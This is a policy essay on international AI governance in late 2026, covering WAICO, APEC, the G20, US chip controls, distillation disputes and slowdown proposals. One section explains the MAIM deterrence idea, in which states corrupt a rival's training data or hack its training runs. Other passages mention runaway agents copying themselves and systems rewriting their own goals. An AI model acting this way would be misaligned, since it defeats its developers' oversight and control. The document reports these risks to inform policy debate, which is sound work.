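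China Economic Review reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If these were shared evenly among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, each would get seven or eight places a year. That may be modest help, but it could make a difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists.

One concern is that WAICO will weaken the UN. China Economic Review describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, although Beijing insists that the UN should have the central role. But the agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, and António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, but said that AI could not be governed "by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

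Members might also struggle to criticise the host. China would provide the headquarters and probably much of the money, and many members use Chinese models. An Ethiopian official who thought a Chinese model was unsafe might hesitate to say so in Shanghai. Members of American-led groups can have the same difficulty with American companies, but several of those members have their own testing institutes.

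WAICO also lacks the countries it would need to limit frontier AI, so for now it is better placed to spread the technology. The United States has not joined, and apart from China, none of the founders named above has a frontier developer or makes the most advanced chips.

### APEC and the G20 in late 2026

APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, has 21 members, which it calls economies so that Taiwan can take part. It is one of the few forums where the United States, China and Taiwan all meet. Japan and South Korea are also members, so APEC includes four of the five economies at the centre of the advanced chip trade outside China. The fifth, the Netherlands, is not a member.

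In 2025 APEC adopted a five-year AI initiative, mainly about growth and skills (APEC, 2025). At a forum in July 2026, it issued a statement whose first priority was the secure development and deployment of AI (APEC, 2026).

The leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November was less ambitious. Shortly before it, China proposed a statement on AI and human welfare that would also address the risks of unsafe development, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that on 17 November the Chinese chair of the officials' meetings said members had reached an important consensus on AI. The leaders then adopted a statement on emerging technologies and jobs. In the text published by Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026), the words "artificial intelligence" appear only in the title of the 2025 initiative, and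 the risks of unsafe development are not mentioned.

The leaders praised APEC's efforts to advance the discussion of AI in their main document, the Shenzhen Outlook. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) described this as very little, given how hard China had been expected to push for AI regulation. The document also mentions the malicious use of AI, alongside data leaks and online fraud, according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). Neither account of the document mentions loss of control.

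UDN also reports that negotiators were still arguing over wording, including the terms "AI" and "SI", the evening before the summit. Taiwan's delegation said the disputes were not simply between America and China, and that APEC often negotiates until the last minute. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that Trump told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," but added that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management.

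City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) describes APEC as voluntary and run by consensus, so the result would not have bound anyone in any case. Vietnam chairs APEC in 2027.

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. In 2019 its leaders, including those of the United States and China, endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's. The leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and the United States, as host, has reduced the usual 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. AI is on the agenda as a field for innovation.

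The host has also decided who attends. Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* reports that Washington excluded South Africa, a full member, from every meeting during the US presidency of the G20. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that it also did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. A new AI safety agreement in Miami therefore looks unlikely, unless Trump and Xi make one between themselves.

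### Do small groups get further?

| Forum | Members or signatories | United States and China both in? | Legal force | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023; 89 and the EU in 2026 | Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi | None | Declarations and company promises |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts nominated by over 30 countries and organisations | The United States did not back the 2026 edition | None | A regular review of the evidence |
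| Institutes' network | Ten | Only the United States | None | Joint tests and guidance |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven countries and the EU | Only the United States | None | Code of conduct and company reports |
| Council of Europe convention | Council members and others that choose to join | Only the United States signed | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | A human rights treaty |
| REAIM | 35 signatories in 2026 | Neither signed in 2026 | None | Principles for military AI |
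| US political declaration | Nearly 60 | Only the United States | None | Practices for military AI |
| WAICO | 29 | Only China | Founding treaty | A new organisation |
| APEC | 21 economies | Both | None | AI initiative and Shenzhen Outlook |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | None | AI principles of 2019 |

None of these forums has both the United States and China as members and also creates legal obligations.

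Small groups have produced more detailed work than large ones. The G7 wrote its code in about five months, and the ten members of the institutes' network published three joint tests in their first year, while 89 countries in New Delhi agreed on no concrete commitment. This is partly because a larger group is more likely to include at least one government that refuses a strict clause. If each government independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting the clause, all ten members of a small group would accept it 60 percent of the time, but all 89 would accept it only about 1 percent of the time. Governments copy their allies, so the actual odds for a large group are better than this.

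A group's size explains only part of what it can agree on, and it seems to matter more whether its members want the same thing. The 28 countries at Bletchley agreed on stronger language about catastrophe than the 21 in APEC did three years later. The G7 and the network mostly contain countries that already trusted each other, and would probably have worked well with 20 such members. The United States and China alone, the smallest possible group that includes both leaders, have agreed to set up an incident channel, which none of the larger forums has done.

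Small groups can also grow. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members agreed to stop trading those chemicals with non-members, and in 1990 they created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member did. An AI agreement could similarly offer members access to chips and help with testing. But the United States supported the ozone agreement from the start, and companies there were already developing substitutes they could sell, whereas frontier AI has no substitute.

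### What states without frontier developers can do together

A country with few customers can't demand much from an AI company. If a safety rule would cost a developer 3 percent of its revenue, a country that provides 1 percent of that revenue can't impose it, because the company would do better to leave. Ten such countries acting together could, because leaving all of them would cost the company 10 percent.

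The EU can influence AI developers everywhere because they want to sell to its 450 million people, even though France is the only one of its 27 members with a well-known developer of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the largest models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it. No summit has bound these companies as firmly. However, the law does not cover military AI, and a company can avoid much of it by keeping a model off the European market.

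Smaller countries could start with their own purchases. Australia and 20 other governments might put the same clause in every contract for AI, requiring the supplier to warn them within 72 hours if one of its agents enters a public system without permission. They could do this without a treaty or asking Washington or Beijing. A supplier would find it easier to follow one common clause than 21 different ones. The clause would not bind companies that sell nothing to these governments, and countries that rely on free Chinese models would have no supplier to sign it.

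Groups of states can also share the work of testing. Safeguards can be weaker in some languages than in others, so a group of African governments could keep one set of tests in Swahili, Amharic and Hausa and publish the results for every new model. Each government could then see whether an American or a Chinese system was safer for its citizens.

A treaty among states that don't build frontier AI would be harder to make effective. The most encouraging precedent is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada and other middle-sized countries negotiated it outside the UN's consensus rules, and 122 states signed it that December. Members have since destroyed tens of millions of mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Russia seem more threatening. Most members also had landmines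 of their own to destroy. States without frontier models have nothing similar to give up, and a promise among them not to build superintelligence would leave every company that might build it free to continue.

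## Competition that strains cooperation

On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department published a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. Politico reported that Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, had pushed the rule through. Chinese negotiators therefore have to decide how far to trust Bessent when he offers cooperation on AI safety while trying to cut off their developers' access to chips.

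How much a hostile measure should lower trust depends on how likely a well-meaning government would have been to take it too. Say Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington wants to coexist safely and a 50 percent chance that it wants permanent dominance. A government that wants coexistence might still restrict chip exports 60 percent of the time, out of fear of the Chinese military, while one that wants dominance would do so 90 percent of the time. A single restriction should then lower Beijing's estimate that Washington wants coexistence from 50 percent to 40 percent, and four separate restrictions should lower it to about 16 percent. If all four came from one decision, the estimate should fall less, because treating them as separate would count the same evidence four times.

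### Chips

The American chip controls date from October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs them, said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Some Chinese developers then rented from data centres in other countries the chips they could not buy.

The November rule addresses these rentals. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for hidden training runs, 750 chips could repeat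 the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months but would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore exempts small customers and mainly affects developers near the frontier. It also covers foreign subsidiaries and firms that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

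Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry thought the rule went against common understandings between the two sides. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry specified which understanding the rule had broken.

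Chen Hong, a Shanghai scholar quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, instead attributes American policy to domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thinks officials in Beijing see it this way too, which gives them a reason to stay close to Trump. This explanation puts Trump's intentions in a better light but raises doubts about his control of his own government. If he could not hold back a chip rule three days before a summit, he may also be unable to deliver a joint limit on training.

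The rule is already having effects. VOA reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, expected in November, may slip to 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company loses all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the American lead to widen in the near term, but China's industry to become less vulnerable as it adapts to domestic chips. If he is right, the controls will delay China's progress but gradually lose their value as a bargaining tool.

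American chip controls also burden other countries. Advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now generally need an American licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and reports to Washington. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for approved companies, and warns of immediate disruption for some Israeli chip designers. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of investment related to data centres since 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*, and shares in two of its suppliers fell nearly 20 percent the day after the announcement.

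The same countries may end up with records that inspectors would need to check compliance with an agreed limit on AI training. Data centres will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and Malaysia plans to make them disclose their chip imports and power use. But Beijing would be unlikely to accept records collected to enforce American controls unless somebody else held and checked them.

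### Closed models and copied ones

Foreign nationals lost access to some Anthropic models in June 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that governments were worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and that Washington had eased a ban on it by early July. A restriction based on nationality excludes British safety testers as well as Chinese spies. Friendly governments could reasonably conclude that their access to American AI depends on decisions they have no say in, which makes a freely downloadable Chinese model more attractive.

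Anthropic had also refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, the *New York Times* reported, according to Semafor. The company had good reason to be careful, because the model could find ways into other people's computers. But the refusal meant that Chinese experts had to judge Mythos without access to it, and four months later China's minister of state security warned that the model threatened the country's infrastructure.

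American companies accuse Chinese ones of getting round such limits by using distillation to copy their models' abilities. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. According to VOA, Moonshot had told Chinese media that Kimi K3's improvements came from architectural changes, not distillation.

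These statements can be partly reconciled. Somebody at Moonshot could have copied outputs that contributed little to K3. Nobody outside the companies can easily check whether this happened, because the accusers, who are also competitors, hold the account records that serve as evidence. Distillation requests can look like ordinary questions, and a developer can spread them over thousands of accounts.

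American officials should lower their trust in Beijing only as far as they think it ordered the copying or could have stopped it. They might learn more by asking Beijing to investigate one well-documented case. A serious investigation would be a credible signal because it could embarrass a national champion. A refusal would support the view that Beijing tolerates the copying.

### Minerals

China's strongest response to the chip controls has been to restrict exports of minerals whose supply it dominates. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened the controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products such as radar, infrared sensors and ammunition. In October 2025 China announced much broader rules on rare earths, which would have required licences even for some foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese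 material. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had pointed a bazooka at the supply chains of the free world. Beijing cited national security, as Washington does for its chip controls.

China and the United States each claimed power over trade between other countries, and each called the other's claim coercion. In the truce of November 2025, China suspended its new rare-earth rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This bargain needed little trust because exporters would notice within days if either side broke it, and the other side could then reinstate its own rule immediately.

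China also suspended the ban on the three minerals, but only until late November 2026. The Straits Times gives 10 January as the next deadline for extending the wider trade truce. As these dates approach, an American official could fear that China will use any shortage to extract concessions on AI, while a Chinese official could see the minerals as the only thing preventing harsher chip controls. Both could be right, and if so, neither side will give up its leverage just because the other finds it threatening.

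### The case for waiting

Some Americans conclude that cooperation should wait until the United States is further ahead. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Dario Amodei wants developers to slow down, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep chips from China and stop model theft and unauthorised distillation, so that China cannot overtake the United States and its allies. On this argument, the leader can use its lead to work on safety. If the lead is seven months, American companies can spend up to seven months on testing without falling behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that stopping distillation completely might add another six months.

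A lead can work this way only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. A company that is seven months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, so it will be reluctant to slow down alone. Chinese developers also have no reason to wait. If they expect the United States to use its lead against them, they will work harder to close it and may cut back on safety to do so.

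Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead would cover, how long it would last and how it would turn into military domination, given that factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, the United States might not be able to control it either. This is a fair challenge to the idea that any lead is decisive, but it is weaker against a narrower fear, such as China finding flaws in American power stations a few months before American engineers can repair them.

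Others think China would exploit talks. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Sceptics also fear that Beijing would use long negotiations to get chip controls eased, or would sign a limit and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. These are good reasons to refuse an agreement that nobody can check, but weaker reasons to refuse a meeting about definitions, where an American delegation can withhold sensitive information.

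Waiting to negotiate is also risky. If the American lead grows, Washington will be able to ask for more, but Beijing will have more reason to think an agreement would keep it in second place. If the lead shrinks, Washington will have passed up its best chance to bargain.

### Talking out of self-interest

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, supports talks without assuming goodwill. Chow reports that she called dialogue "self-preservation" because it lets Americans see where Chinese AI is going and what succeeds or fails. Without talks, she said, the United States would be less able to understand where China is vulnerable, "much less how to exploit it".

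If the United States and China come to talks mainly to look for each other's weaknesses, both will send people who say very little. But even a guarded meeting can reveal something useful. An American who asks three times how China would detect an AI agent copying itself, and gets a vague answer each time, has learned that China may not be able to detect it.

The senators who favour talks are also cautious about them. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, said he was open to them but needed to see the details. James Lankford, a Republican, wanted the two countries to discuss parameters for an international agreement.

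### Chips for safety

Under a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would ease its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. Each would get something it wants but cannot easily get alone.

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He wants narrow talks on extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. For example, both countries could discuss how to organise attempts to make a model misbehave without revealing the prompts they use or their specialist biological data. His colleague Matt Sheehan favours what he calls "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic.

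There are strong reasons to agree with them. A chip keeps working for years after a promise lapses, and a Chinese developer could use it to train the kind of model that worries US officials. If managing extreme risks is already in China's interest, as Singer argues, offering chips in exchange would also give Beijing a reason to hold back safety measures until the chips arrived.

Beijing might also value American chips less than Americans assume. In July 2025 Washington relaxed its export controls to let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weakened chip designed for China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators treated the offer with suspicion, questioning Nvidia about possible backdoors and discouraging companies from buying the chip.

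The contrary argument favors bargaining over chip controls. Beijing may not put much political effort into talks that offer only a discussion of risks, especially if it shares Fudan University's view that chip policy is a test of sincerity. American leverage may also shrink as Huawei's chips improve. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether China's domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Anyone who expects them to succeed has reason to want a bargain over the controls soon.

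A smaller version could avoid the worst problems by renting out computing power on chips that stay outside China, instead of selling the chips. The November rule has made this easier, because operators that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case. BIS could attach safety conditions to some licences, such as independent testing and incident reports, and withdraw a licence if the customer stopped complying. Beijing might still refuse to let an American bureau regulate its companies, so BIS would have to choose conditions that American customers also accepted.

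### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to restrain rivals without negotiating an agreement. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI and now leads Meta's AI work. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and compare it with nuclear deterrence.

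Under MAIM, each state watches its rivals' AI projects and sabotages any bid for superintelligence that would let one state dominate the others. States could start covertly, by having an insider corrupt the training data or by hacking the computers to make training fail. If that did not work, they could openly attack the data centre's power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Since every state expects this response, none makes such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments spell out how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities and develop ways to inspect one another's projects.

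Deterrence is appealing because it doesn't require governments to trust each other's promises. Sabotage would reduce the payoff from racing while others hold back, so restraint could be stable even between governments that care little about a shared catastrophe.

Detection is one difficulty. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a real bid or mistake ordinary work for one. For example, if a rival has a 5 percent chance of making a bid in a given year, and spies would raise the alarm in 80 percent of real cases and 10 percent of harmless ones, only about 30 percent of alarms would be real. A state that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that had kept within the limits.

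Sabotage may also achieve little. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. AI developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a crash may set them back only hours or days. Subtle corruption would do more damage if the developer didn't notice it. Protecting models from theft, which Hendrycks and colleagues also want, makes sabotage harder.

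Escalation is the greatest danger. An attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power, whose leaders might expect more to follow. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. They held back, even though they knew where the main sites were and China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A threat to attack China is even less believable now that it has nuclear weapons. AI also adds a new risk, because a runaway AI agent in a rival's data centre could look just like the first stage of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), even if no one had ordered an attack.

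Finally, the states need to know what would provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* is especially concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI carries out AI research by itself and quickly builds ever better successors. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red line should come earlier, because after that point it could be too late to intervene. But developers approach such a line in small steps. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. No government has publicly said which step would provoke an attack.

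MAIM's supporters can reply that nuclear deterrence also worked with vague red lines, and that uncertainty about an attack may make a government more careful. The fear of sabotage probably discourages some reckless projects, but it is a poor basis for a stable peace. The inspections that would make MAIM safer are also much the same as those an agreement would need.

### Should anyone slow down?

Amodei's September essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, rather than stop training models, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier".

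China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's essay as proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The policy commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei sought Chinese cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Their criticism is understandable, but a private company's essay is weak evidence of American policy, especially when the president rejects its main proposal.

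Amodei's tone may have made things worse. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary increased public resistance to cooperating against common threats. He suggests talking about what both countries could lose. The study looked at the public, not leaders, so it is weak evidence of how Xi would respond.

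On 30 November both companies' leaders published new proposals. Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train successors. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. If the rule applied only to American companies and each wait delayed them by its full length, a seven-month lead would be long enough for three waits of 60 days or two of 90.

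In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Laboratories would agree on thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

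A shared measure would help laboratories know whether their rivals were slowing down too, but perplexity is a flawed one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's own chief scientist considers it hard to compare between laboratories, and that it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, and the plan doesn't settle who would enforce the limits, so Chinese developers would have little reason to rely on it.

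Both companies also support three bills in Congress that would tighten chip controls, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Amodei sees no contradiction, because he thinks a larger lead would give American companies more time. Chinese officials can cite the bills as further evidence that the slowdown is meant for China.

Trump rejected global AI regulation in Shenzhen, and the next day he said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". China's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump seems to object more to rules written by many governments than to an arrangement with a single government.

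Chinese opinion on AI risk is mixed. On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs cites Sheehan's view that this was the strongest such language in an outlet this authoritative. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers doubt that it marks a change of policy.

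At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, senior Chinese advisers rejected the American calls to slow down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao did not want development restricted over "one concern or another". But he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought evidence and markets should set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. He wanted mandatory incident reporting and compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation, according to Free Press Journal.

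Gong's comparison is closer to Amodei's position than he may have intended. Aviation regulators ground aircraft they think are unsafe. In March 2019, after two crashes, China grounded Boeing's 737 MAX two days before the United States did. Grounding one type of aircraft doesn't stop aviation, and a government could similarly halt one AI model without stopping AI as a whole.

### Where the positions overlap

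| | Slow frontier development? | Rules they support |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes, while democracies stay ahead | Outside evaluators, waiting periods and a government power to halt models |
| Altman and Brockman | At agreed thresholds, until safeguards are ready | Standards shared by laboratories |
| Trump | No | "Joint guardrails" with China, but no global regulation |
| Xi | He has not called for it | Shared rules and human control |
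| Gao and Gong | No | Limits on systems that rewrite their goals; mandatory incident reports |

Incident reporting has the widest support. Gong wants to make it compulsory, OpenAI told Australia's parliament that it would welcome compulsory reporting, and Trump and Xi have agreed to a channel for passing on warnings. For that channel, the two governments still need to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents they must report, as Gong proposes.

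Amodei and Gao also partly agree on self-improving AI. Amodei wants a speed limit on it, and Gao would restrict systems that rewrite their own goals. These rules differ because a model can help train a better successor without changing either model's goals, but both men worry about systems that change in ways their developers did not choose. Washington and Beijing could each require developers to report any system that altered its own training or goals without permission, and then exchange summaries of the reports. Neither country would have to slow down or accept a global regulator.

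Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the Hong Kong discussion, pointed out that any rule of this kind has a weakness because companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A duty to report afterwards would work even then, as long as the company noticed and could still switch the model off.
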